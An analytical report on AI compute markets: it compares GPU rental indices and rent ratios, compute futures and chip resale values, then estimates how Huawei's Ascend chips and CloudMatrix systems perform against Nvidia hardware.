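The growth of the largest sites also suggests that at least the biggest buyers can get power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, capacity grows almost ninefold in 22 months. A GB300 has only about twice the H200's FP8 speed per kilowatt of site power, so the record site's power must have grown roughly fourfold or more.

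Capital could also become a limit. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors and customers have paid for that growth so far, but spending that quadruples every year is hard to sustain. Epoch AI examined whether financing could become a bottleneck in the August 2026 issue of its *Gradient Updates* newsletter, using Anthropic as its case.

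Whether power or chips are in shorter supply probably differs between companies and over time. A company with a finished building and a fixed grid connection is short of power until the connection grows, while one with several powered sites and a small allocation of chips is short of chips. If power were the main shortage everywhere, operators would be replacing working H100s with GB300s, which do far more computation per megawatt, and H100s would be cheap to rent.

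## What rental and resale prices reveal

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from about $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, although much faster chips were already on the market.

Rental prices offer a way to compare chips without choosing a benchmark or weighting specifications. Renters spend their own money on real jobs, so if they know what each chip can do and can choose freely among competing sellers, a chip that rents for twice as much as another should be worth about twice as much to them. The price ratio would reflect differences in memory, links and software. The market for AI chips only partly meets these conditions.

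### When a rent ratio measures worth

Even in a perfect market, the price ratio of two chips reflects their relative worth to renters who are undecided between them, not an average over all workloads. If a B200 costs twice as much as an H100, renters choose the B200 if it would do three times as much of their work, and the H100 if the B200 would do only 1.5 times as much. Workloads do differ this much. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2025), in *Agora*, ran eight language models on an eight-chip B200 server and found that their use of a single resource, such as memory bandwidth, varied by a factor of up to 45, although a renter would have paid the same hourly rate for all of them.

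Renters also have to predict how fast their jobs will run, which is hard when a software update can double a chip's output.

Competition is limited too. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, says in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that companies negotiate most large deals privately, the biggest companies may have considerable power over prices, and rents vary widely by provider, region and contract. Outsiders mostly see list prices, which rarely match what large customers pay, according to BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets* (2026).

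Chip-hours are not standardized either. The rent usually includes a share of the server, storage, network and technical support. If B200s come with better networks than H100s, the ratio of their rents partly reflects the network and overstates the B200 chip's advantage.

Finally, prices have to move when demand does. Providers of on-demand chips, which customers rent by the hour without a commitment, usually keep the same price for months. When demand rises, the chips sell out before the price goes up. SemiAnalysis recorded no on-demand H100s available from February to April 2026. When chips are sold out, the list price is only a lower bound on what renters would pay.

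### How the indices differ

SemiAnalysis reports that most rental volume is in contracts of six months or longer. Its one-year index therefore relies on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, checked against actual transactions. SemiAnalysis publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and the $1.70 and $2.35 above are midpoints. It also has a composite index, which its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes as a weighted average of prices from across the market. The largest weights go to hyperscale clouds, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and smaller ones to neoclouds, which specialise in renting out GPUs.

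Other indices cover different parts of the market. Silicon Data publishes indices of on-demand rents at neoclouds. Ornn's daily index is a common source for spot rents, the prices of spare capacity. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) takes the median of posted prices at dozens of providers and reports on-demand, spot and reserved rents separately.

| Index | Source of prices | Type of rental | Providers |
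|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year | Survey | One-year contract | Mainly neoclouds |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | Collected prices, plus the survey for the H100 | Mixed | All types, weighted towards hyperscale clouds |
| Silicon Data | Hourly rental prices | On-demand | Neoclouds |
| Ornn | Daily market values | Spot | Not specified |
| Sarı | Posted prices | On-demand, spot and reserved | All types, equally weighted |

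Measured rental prices depend heavily on which providers and rental terms a tracker covers. In early November 2026, Sarı found on-demand listings for the H200 from $2.09 an hour at the provider Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure, a 6.6-fold range. Spot rents for chips of that generation were typically 46% below the same provider's on-demand rents. At that discount, a spot H200 at the cheapest provider would cost about a twelfth as much as an on-demand one at the most expensive, so two H200 trackers could differ by up to twelve times without either being wrong. The choice of provider also affects H100 indices. In November, the on-demand median at the provider Lium was less than half the median across all providers.

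Spot rents for the same chip can also vary widely. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s at Amazon. That was three to six times Ornn's spot index at around that time.

### H100 rents since 2023

| Period | One-year contract, per hour | Composite index, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
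| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | n/a |

The one-year rent fell by more than 40% between late 2023 and October 2025, then rose by 38% in five months, one of the sharpest changes in the market's short history. The composite barely moved during that rise, probably because posted prices are slow to change, so an analyst who followed only the composite would have missed it.

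By November 2026, Sarı's median rental price for the H100 was $3.92 on demand and $3.26 reserved. These figures come from posted prices and a different set of providers, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they give no sign that rents had fallen back.

Median prices for groups of chips can mislead when the chips in the group change. Sarı's median for the newest group rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The group has four members, and $5.45 is the midpoint between the MI300X at $2.92 and the B200 at $7.99. The B200 only reached the rental market around September 2025, so much of the apparent price rise comes from newer, more expensive chips joining the group.

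### Why an old chip's rent can rise

A single chip's rent depends on how scarce computing is in general, but the ratio of two chips' rents removes much of that effect. Suppose a B200 does twice as much work as an H100. When B200s are easy to rent at $2.31 an hour, an H100 is worth renting only at about $1.16 or less. If a shortage raises the B200's rent to $4.95, an H100 is worth renting at up to $2.48, although it still does half as much work as a B200.

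In early 2026, demand grew faster than supply. SemiAnalysis attributes the growth largely to AI agents, open-weight models, and image and video generation. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* reports that the Ornn H100 index rose after new open-weight models came out. Anyone can run such a model on rented chips, so each popular release brings new renters.

Supply was slow to respond. Server makers reacted to higher memory prices by raising their own prices more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled purchases. AI developers also renewed their contracts for H100s and H200s, which kept those chips from returning to the market. By spring, customers had booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

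Older chips can also remain competitive for some jobs. SemiAnalysis considers the newest racks best for serving large mixture-of-experts models, but says H100s can offer the best value for training. Where they do, renters have little reason to switch to a newer chip.

### The B200 and H200 in spring 2026

Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, used Ornn's data to show that the B200's spot price rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. Its premium over the H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80, which implies that the H200's price rose from about $2.03 to about $3.15. The March premium is approximate because Tunguz also gives $0.28 as the premium for November 2025.

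| B200 relative to H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Spot rent, early March 2026 | about 1.14 |
| Memory capacity | 1.36 |
| Spot rent, late April 2026 | 1.57 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.67 |
| 8-bit FLOP/s | 2.27 |

The April rent ratio is close to the bandwidth ratio and well below the ratio of peak FLOPs. This is weak evidence that the market values chips mainly by their bandwidth, because the rent ratio was 1.14 six weeks earlier and the hardware had not changed. As the rent ratio rose, it also passed the ratio of memory capacities. With several specifications to compare, one will often be close to the current price ratio by chance.

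The March ratio is hard to explain by performance. By the roofline calculation, a job that keeps either chip's memory or arithmetic units busy should run between 1.67 and 2.27 times as fast on a B200. At a 14% premium, nearly everyone with such a job should have preferred the B200. Tunguz attributes the earlier fall in the premium to a large supply of new B200s, which seems the most likely reason it was so low. Even at a price ratio of 1.57, the B200 looks like the better value for these jobs. Customers still renting H200s may have had jobs that gained less from the newer chip or software that did not yet run well on it, or they may have been unable to get a B200.

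Tunguz links the rise to new AI models, and suggests that GPT-5.5's longer context required Blackwell's memory. The timing doesn't support that example, because OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 on 23 April, after most of the six-week rise. Major releases are also frequent enough that almost any price jump will come soon after one.

Over the same six weeks, the H200's rent rose by about 55%, so its owners were earning more. Tunguz calls the B200's widening premium a sign of depreciation, and the H200 did lose value relative to the B200.

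### What other pairs show

Some pairs are more informative because the chips differ in fewer ways. The H100 and H200 have the same peak arithmetic speed, so the difference in their rents mainly reflects the H200's larger and faster memory. In Sarı's November data, the H200 cost 18% more to rent ($4.61 compared with $3.92). Renters evidently pay for memory, which a ranking by peak FLOPs ignores. But this premium is much smaller than the H200's 79% to 115% lead in the Llama benchmark discussed earlier, so many renters presumably run jobs that benefit less from the better memory.

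One pair of chips can't show how much of the premium is for bandwidth and how much is for memory capacity. The B300 cost 17% more than the B200, with the same bandwidth and 8-bit speed. It has 50% more memory and 50% more FP4 speed, so the extra 17% may reflect either or both.

The MI300X's peak FLOPs are a third higher than the H100's, but its median on-demand rent was about a quarter lower, at $2.92. This fits the earlier tests, in which the chip fell far short of its peak. The lower rent may also reflect the trouble of moving programs from Nvidia's software to AMD's, which is unrelated to the chip's speed.

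The type of contract can change the ratio between two chips' rents as much as the choice of chips. A B300 rented for 2.4 times as much as an H100 on demand ($9.32 versus $3.92), but only 1.5 times as much when reserved ($5.02 versus $3.26). The on-demand and reserved medians come from different groups of providers, which may explain part of the difference between the two ratios. An analyst should at least take both rents from the same index, month and type of contract, and preferably average the ratio over several months.

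### Estimating a price for each specification

Hedonic regression uses many products at once to estimate how much each feature adds to the price. Economists often apply it to houses and computers. For AI chips, a simple version would be:

ln(rent) = a + b₁ ln(FLOP/s) + b₂ ln(bandwidth) + b₃ ln(capacity) + adjustments for provider, contract and month

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a is a constant, and each b is roughly the percentage by which rent rises when that specification rises by 1%. If b₂ were 0.5, a chip with 10% more bandwidth would rent for about 5% more, other things being equal. These estimates could supply the weights for a composite score, since they would be based on what renters pay instead of an analyst's judgement.

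No one seems to have published a regression of this kind for AI-chip rents. The nearest equivalent may be Barkr's Global GPU Price Index, a monthly, quality-adjusted index of second-hand prices. Such an index tracks the general price level but doesn't give a price for each specification.

A small calculation with Sarı's November medians shows why the estimates would be fragile. Without the adjustments, four chips (the H100, H200, B200 and B300) are just enough to solve the equation exactly. The solution implies that 10% more arithmetic speed raises the rent by 6% and 10% more memory capacity raises it by 4%, but, absurdly, that 10% more bandwidth lowers it by 1%. If the H200's median were 10% higher, a small change given the range of its listings, the effect of bandwidth would become positive and the effect of arithmetic speed would fall from 6% to about 3%.

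More observations of the same four chips would not help much, because the specifications tend to improve together from one generation to the next. Chips with unusual combinations of specifications, such as the H20 with its slow arithmetic and fast memory, are the most informative. But these chips often differ in other ways that affect the rent, including their software and where companies may sell them.

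Charging for each resource separately might eventually produce better data. Agora does this by measuring how much each customer uses the arithmetic units, memory bandwidth and links, and adding a charge for each to a fixed charge for occupying the chip. However, McDougall and colleagues assumed charges under which the fixed charge and the three resource charges each make up a quarter of the bill for a customer with average use. The system would show what renters think bandwidth is worth only if providers let the resource charges vary with demand.

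### Futures on chip rents

A futures contract lets a buyer and seller agree now on a price for a later date. CME Group, an American exchange operator, planned to start trading two contracts based on chip rents on 5 October 2026, one for the H100 and one for the B200, according to its *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). Each covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month. The contracts settle in cash, so the buyer receives or pays the difference in price without getting access to a chip. They follow Silicon Data's indices of on-demand rents at neoclouds, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*.

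CME did not launch the contracts in October as planned. *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the CFTC extended its review to 9 November and that CME left the start date open. In mid-November, CME still described the contracts as pending review. A rival plan from Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn also needs approval. *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the exchanges Nodal and Architect need approval for their plans too. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, has questioned the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

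One of the CFTC's concerns is manipulation. Cloud companies set the posted rates that go into some indices, so a company with a large position in futures could profit by changing its own rates. According to Friedman's *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset*, Architect's planned contracts would settle on the average of Ornn's daily values. Averaging makes it less profitable to distort the price on any one day, but it protects less against a company that changes its rates for a whole month.

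The futures may also protect some companies poorly. A company renewing one-year H100 rental contracts would have faced a 38% price increase between October 2025 and March 2026. If Silicon Data's index moved as little as SemiAnalysis' composite did, futures would have covered almost none of that increase.

Futures would add prices for future dates to the evidence for comparing chips. CME plans to list contracts for each of the next 36 months. The ratio of B200 to H100 prices for a month three years away would show how well traders expect the older chip to hold its value. If enough people trade the contracts, that ratio would also be useful to people outside the market.

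### Resale values and useful lives

A second-hand chip's price should roughly equal the income its buyer expects from it, after running costs and with later income discounted:

Resale value ≈ sum over remaining years of (rent − running cost per hour) × hours rented ÷ (1 + r)^year

Suppose an H100 rents for $1.70 an hour, costs $0.50 an hour to run and is always in use. Suppose also that it has four years left, its net income falls by 25% a year, and the buyer requires a 10% yearly return. The chip is then worth about $23,500. If the rent rises to $2.35 for one year and then returns to its old path, the chip's value rises by 22%. If the rise instead lifts net income by the same proportion in all four years, the value rises by 54%. A resale price therefore gives information about how long buyers expect high rents to last.

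Barkr finds that resale prices have been steadier than rents, and that rents have not predicted later changes in resale prices. This may be because buyers regard much of the movement in rents as temporary, as the calculation suggests. Second-hand sales may also be too infrequent for prices to respond quickly.

Resale values matter most in the dispute over how long chips last. Companies spread a chip's purchase price over the years they expect to use it, and the number of years they choose greatly affects their reported profits. At a launch price of $34,000, an H100 costs $0.65 an hour over six years and $1.29 over three. According to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts criticised cloud companies for using six years because most observers expected rents to fall steeply as Blackwell chips arrived.

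Rental prices since then have supported the longer estimate. SemiAnalysis reports that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, some of them through 2028. The A100, from 2020, still had a median on-demand rent of $1.94 in November 2026. The V100, from 2017, was listed at around $0.99, though a listing doesn't prove anyone pays that price.

However, old chips have earned well during a severe shortage, which is weak evidence of how chips bought in 2026 will do in 2032. An operator will retire a working chip when its rent no longer covers its running costs, or when a new chip would earn enough extra from the same power and space to justify buying it. If supply catches up with demand, both could happen well before a chip is six years old. SemiAnalysis expects rents to keep rising for now, but says that the arrival of large numbers of GB300s,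 among other things, could change this. It sells rental data and helps arrange rentals, so it has some interest in an active market.

Lenders have no good reference for what a chip will be worth at the end of a loan, and no active futures market to supply one, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan*. A later revision of the paper by McDougall and colleagues reports that in mid-2026 Nvidia put together a $500 billion financing package for data centres that included a guarantee of older chips' resale value. The guarantee is a sign of Nvidia's confidence, but it also suggests that investors did not want to take the whole risk. If Nvidia has to support resale prices under such guarantees, those prices will be weaker evidence of what old chips can do.

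### Prices in China

Yan and colleagues used rents for the H800 and H20, both made for the Chinese market, that were more than twice those StepFun assumed. But the ratio of the H20's rent to the H800's was similar in the two studies, at 0.35 for Yan and colleagues and 0.40 for StepFun. Both figures fall between the H20's peak FLOPs (0.15 times the H800's) and its bandwidth (1.19 times the H800's), which seems reasonable for a chip that is good at decode and poor at training. This is weak evidence, because neither study set out to survey the market.

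Where export rules block a chip, scarcity and legal risk also affect its price. Smugglers charge more to cover the risk of losing the chips or being prosecuted. If a banned chip does three times as much work as a legal one but sells for five times as much, counting it as five legal chips would overstate its performance. Some buyers may still have good reasons to pay the premium, such as a shortage of space or a model that the legal chip can't run well.

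Legal risk can also lower the price of renting banned chips, because the renter may lose access to them without warning. The ratio of a banned chip's price to a legal chip's price in China could therefore overstate or understate their relative performance. Comparing prices for the same chip inside and outside China avoids this problem, since performance is the same, and roughly shows how much the restrictions add to its cost.

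## Estimating the performance of Huawei's Ascend chips and CloudMatrix systems

Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about a fifth of the peak 8-bit speed of Nvidia's B200 and half the memory bandwidth, but its output ranges from 36% to 93% of the B200's in charts from DeepSeek, depending on how many requests each chip handles at once. An estimate of an Ascend chip's performance therefore has to specify the workload. It should also be a range, because published specifications differ and most tests come from Huawei or its partners.

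### The four chips

| Chip | FP16 (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit (TFLOP/s or TOPS) | FP4 (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Dies and memory type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 280–320 | n/a | none | 64 | 1.6 | One die, HBM |
| 910C | 706–800 | 1,410–1,600 (INT8) | none | 128 | 3.2 | Two dies of 665 mm², HBM |
| 950PR | 425–486 | 804–1,000 | 1,560–2,000 | 112 or 128 | 1.4–1.6 | Two dies of 400 mm², probably LPDDR |
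| 950DT | 425–547 | 804–1,034 | 1,560–2,007 | 96 or 144 | 4 | Two dies of 400 mm², HBM |

The 910B is the least well documented. A hobbyist site, evokernel-specs, lists 320 TFLOP/s, while the ridge point that StepFun used in its cost comparison implies 280. Both could be right, since Huawei has made at least four versions of the chip.

The 910C joins two dies in one package. It is usually rated at 780 to 800 TFLOP/s at FP16, but two papers imply less. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides throughput by a peak of about 1,500 TOPS at INT8, which suggests 750 TFLOP/s at FP16. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), on training with Ascend systems, uses about 353 TFLOP/s per "chip", which is evidently one die, so a package would have 706 TFLOP/s. A middle value of 750 TFLOP/s seems reasonable.

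Huawei made the 950's dies much smaller than the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks this was probably to improve yield, the share of dies that work, since larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, produced many of the 910C's dies, but the 950 relies more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose process is less mature.

Many dies and memory stacks miss their targets. Shan and Patel (2026) explain in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. The 950DT comes with 36, 32 or 28 matrix cores, and only the 36-core version reaches the usually quoted 1,000 TFLOP/s at FP8. The 28-core version reaches 804 TFLOP/s, or 0.41 H100-equivalents instead of 0.5.

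Memory supply also explains why Huawei split the 950 into two versions. In early 2026, China's largest memory maker, CXMT, produced too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips, but plenty of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory common in phones. Epoch AI infers from the specifications and a purported photograph that the 950PR uses LPDDR or something similar. Such memory suits prefill, while the scarce HBM goes into the 950DT, which is for decode and training. At FP8, the 950PR's ridge point is around 600 operations per byte, and the 950DT's is 200 to 260.

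Nvidia's closest equivalent to the 950PR is the RTX Pro 6000, which also has 2,000 TFLOP/s at FP4 and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. The B300 is a better match for the 950DT.

### The 950DT and B300 per dollar

Epoch AI compares the 950DT and the B300 at assumed prices of $20,000 and $40,000. The FP8 and capacity rows below apply the same prices to other specifications.

| Per $1,000 | B300 | 950DT | B300's lead |
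|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed (TFLOP/s) | 338 | 100 | 3.4-fold |
| FP8 speed (TFLOP/s) | 113 | 50 | 2.3-fold |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 7.2 | 7.2 | none |

The 950DT's price is a guess because no authoritative figure exists, but it is plausible given that a CloudMatrix system reportedly costs $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per 910C including the network. If the 950DT cost $15,000, the B300's lead in FP4 compute per dollar would fall to 2.5-fold, and the 950DT would offer a third more bandwidth per dollar than the B300. At $20,000, the 28-core version with 96 GB would trail the B300 4.3-fold in FP4 compute per dollar and 1.5-fold in memory capacity per dollar.

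Equal bandwidth matters most for decode, but even there Epoch AI expects Nvidia to do better in practice because its software makes fuller use of the hardware.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs in one scale-up domain. Twelve of its 16 racks hold 32 Ascend chips each, and the other four hold network switches.

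Copper cables can't carry such fast signals across 16 racks, so Huawei uses optical links. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. Nvidia announced a comparable system of 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Zuo and colleagues report that in Huawei's network, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and the extra delay is under a microsecond.

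| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak at BF16, a 16-bit format (PFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity (TB) | 49 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power | n/a | n/a | 4.1 |

Published estimates put CloudMatrix's power per FLOP at 2.3, 2.5 or 2.6 times the GB200's. Patel and colleagues give 2.6 in their subtitle and 2.5 in their text. The 2.5 is consistent with their own numbers, in which CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times the power and delivers 1.67 times the FLOP/s, a ratio of 2.46. The same power ratio also reproduces their figures for power per unit of memory bandwidth (1.9 times the GB200's) and memory capacity (1.2 times). For the FLOP figure to be 2.3, CloudMatrix would have to draw only 3.8 times as much power. If the 910C's peak is 750 TFLOP/s instead of the 781 they assume, the figure rises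 to about 2.6. The best single estimate is therefore 2.5, and 2.3 is probably too low.

If the GB200's share of site power is 1.87 kW, as SemiAnalysis estimates, these ratios imply about 1.4 kW per 910C. Patel and colleagues do not consider the extra power a limiting factor in China.

Few figures are available for the 950's power draw. The 950PR that Shan and Patel tested drew 203 watts with no program running, according to the chip's own readout, and Huawei rates a card with the 28-core version at under 600 watts.

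### What larger SuperPoDs can make up for

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 950DTs. With the best version of the chip, it would match about 15 GB300 racks in FP4 speed, 23 in FP8 speed and 57 in memory bandwidth.

These totals are a poor measure of how well the chips work together. In an NVL72 rack or CloudMatrix 384, every chip can send data at full speed at once, whatever the destination. Huawei can't build such a network for 8,192 chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups through another layer of switches. Traffic to a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. The advertised 1 TB/s each way is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, but the data may reach another chip more slowly.

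A large domain helps most with mixture-of-experts models. If operators spread the experts over more chips, each chip stores and reads fewer weights, which leaves more memory for caches. The messages are small, so slower links matter less. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 this way on 160 chips, with one expert on each die.

Spreading a model's experts over more chips stops raising throughput well before 8,192 chips. According to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, DeepSeek got more throughput by spreading experts over 64 chips instead of eight. But DeepSeek warns in its documentation that once memory bandwidth stops being the limit, spreading them further only adds communication. For prefill, it uses groups of two to eight chips. An operator serving such a model would therefore divide a SuperPoD into many separate groups, leaving much of the long-distance network little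 used.

Training a very large model would use more of that network, so its weakest connections would matter more. Huawei has not published bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other, and Epoch AI thinks there is too little evidence from real workloads to assume that SuperPoDs fully offset the chips' disadvantage. Using more chips also takes more power, leads to more failures and requires more HBM, the component Huawei has the most difficulty getting.

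### The 910C in inference

Press reports in 2025 said that DeepSeek had rated the 910C at 60% of an H100's inference performance. The figure is hard to use because it is usually reported without a model, batch size or latency target. The 910C has about 76% of the H100's peak FP16 throughput and 96% of its memory bandwidth, so both specifications suggest a higher figure. Immature software could explain the difference.

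Zuo and colleagues, from Huawei and the Chinese inference company SiliconFlow, give far more detail. They ran DeepSeek R1 at INT8 on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. They compared their results with published results from the open-source serving program SGLang on H100s and from DeepSeek on H800s.

| DeepSeek R1, per chip | 910C | H100, SGLang | H800, DeepSeek profile |
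|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, default (tokens per second) | 5,655 | 6,288 | n/a |
| Prefill, ideal load balance (tokens per second) | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
| Decode (tokens per second) | 1,943 | 2,172 | 2,325 |
| Time per output token (ms) | 49.4 | 55.6 | 50.2 |
| Simultaneous requests per chip in decode | 96 | 128 | 128 |

The prefill figure in the paper's abstract, 6,688 tokens per second, is a projection that assumes every expert receives an equal share of the work. The default system processed 5,655. The H800's 7,839 may also reflect a nearly ideal balance, so it should be compared with the projection. In either row, the 910C does about 90% as much prefill as the H100.

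In decode, the 910C also reaches about 90% of the H100's throughput, with slightly faster responses. For the H800, the fairer comparison is the 2,325 tokens per second from DeepSeek's profile. The 910C beats the lower H800 figure in the paper, 1,850, but that is DeepSeek's reported average for its deployed service, with longer contexts. In a separate check with prompts of about 2,000 tokens, the 910C produced 2,360 tokens per second, or 85% of the 2,790 per chip that LMSYS reported for H100s.

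The 910C's results depend heavily on the speed each user gets.

| Limit on time per output token | Simultaneous requests per 910C | Output tokens per second per 910C |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 96 | 1,943 |
| 30 ms | 24 | 974 |
| 15 ms | 8 | 538 |

The Nvidia baselines only cover latencies around 50 ms, so these tests can't show how the 910C compares in a faster service. The tests also assume that 70% of the tokens drafted in speculative decoding are correct, as the SGLang test does. Because Zuo and colleagues tested prefill and decode separately, the system would reach both headline rates at once only with one particular mix of prompt and output tokens. With 4,096-token prompts and the default prefill rate, prefill and decode would be balanced across the 256 chips at about 2,350 output tokens per request.

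Zuo and colleagues emphasise tokens per TFLOP, which is throughput divided by the chip's 8-bit peak. At the ideal balance, the 910C scores 4.45 in prefill and 1.29 in decode, against 3.75 and 1.10 for the H100. These scores show that the software uses the 910C's arithmetic units well, but a chip can also score high because it has few such units. Zhang and colleagues ran the same model on H20 servers, also with 4,096-token inputs, and those servers score about 7.0 in prefill and 2.4 in decode, well above both chips. Per unit of memory bandwidth, the 910C's decode rate is 6% below the H100's.

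The INT8 model scored about as well as DeepSeek's own service on 16 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics, so counting INT8 as equal to FP8 is fair for this model. Prefill throughput rose by up to 52% when the chips fetched stored caches over the fast network instead of the ordinary data-centre network.

CloudMatrix's energy efficiency also looks better compared with Hopper than with Blackwell. If an H100 needs the 1.67 kW of site power that Nvidia gives for an H200, the H100 and CloudMatrix's Ascend chips both produce about 1,300 output tokens per second per kilowatt in these tests.

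These results come from engineers tuning their own product, and the baselines are other people's results from 2025. They are good evidence of what the 910C can do when experts tune it, but an ordinary customer may get lower performance.

### DeepSeek on the Ascend 950

Ascend software has improved since then. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software could run them on the first day. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that when V4 was released in April 2026, Huawei's programming software, CANN, could also run it on the first day, while AMD's software did not work well. DeepSeek has served part of its traffic on Huawei chips since V4's release.

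Epoch AI calls CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA, while Shan and Patel call the Huawei ecosystem mature and well developed. They may have different users in mind. DeepSeek has written its own Ascend versions of its main software libraries, but a company with an unusual model and fewer engineers would have a harder time. Huawei has made the 950 easier to program by supporting SIMT, the style of execution that CUDA is based on.

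*DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's tuned attention program runs at 425 TFLOP/s in prefill and 372 TFLOP/s in decode on the Ascend 950. DeepSeek puts these speeds at 98.5% and 86.1% of what the chip can do. The B200 reaches 1,350 and 1,024 TFLOP/s, or 60% and 46% of its 16-bit peak. With this tuning, the 950 runs attention at about a third of the B200's speed, although its peak is only about a fifth as high.

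On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports. DeepSeek also published figures from its live service on 950DTs. With inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received 138 tokens per second. The wait was probably this short only because most of the input was already cached.

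DeepSeek also reported that, at 80% load and off-peak prices, each 950DT earned 117.9 yuan an hour, 37% of the 318.1 yuan earned by an unnamed rival chip. Revenue serves as a composite score because it weights input and output tokens by price. 赵 thinks the rival is probably a B200 or GB200, because those are the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek's code supports. It is less clear who tested the rival. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) says that DeepSeek took the rival's numbers from public benchmarks. If so, the two chips may have been tested under different conditions.

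DeepSeek's charts give a fuller comparison with the B200. The article on 钛媒体 reports values read off the charts for 64 chips of each type running the same model with contexts of about 130,000 tokens.

| Requests per chip | 950DT, output tokens per second | B200, output tokens per second | 950DT relative to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
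| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

With eight requests, the 950DT's output relative to the B200's is much higher than its relative bandwidth (50%) or 8-bit speed (18%), so neither resource can be limiting the B200. The time probably goes to delays that are similar on both chips, such as starting operations and waiting for messages. As requests are added, the B200 can use its extra bandwidth and arithmetic speed, and the 950DT falls behind.

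Few services would run at eight requests per chip, because each token would cost too much. DeepSeek's live speed of 138 tokens per second is close to the figure of about 130 shown in the charts at 64 requests per chip, so DeepSeek may be running near that load. This is only an inference, because DeepSeek has not said how many requests its chips handle. At 64 requests per chip, the 950DT produces 47% of the B200's output.

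In prefill, the ratio stayed between 36% and 38% regardless of how much work each chip received. A 2026 news digest from 中财网, *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速*, gives 33% for prefill and 42% for decode but does not specify the load.

DeepSeek is a more credible source than Huawei because it buys chips from both companies, but it also works closely with Huawei and has spent months tuning for the 950. Its code is public, so others can repeat the tests. Shan and colleagues said in June that they planned to compare Huawei's chips with the H200 and B200 on one benchmark, which would be more independent. They also noticed that Huawei reports the time per decode step rather than per token. Readers have to adjust for the number of drafted tokens accepted in their own use, so the reported figure doesn't depend on an unrealistic acceptance rate.

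### Training

The evidence on training is much thinner. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. This shows that a large training run could fail outright on Ascend at that time, but not how fast the chips were while they worked.

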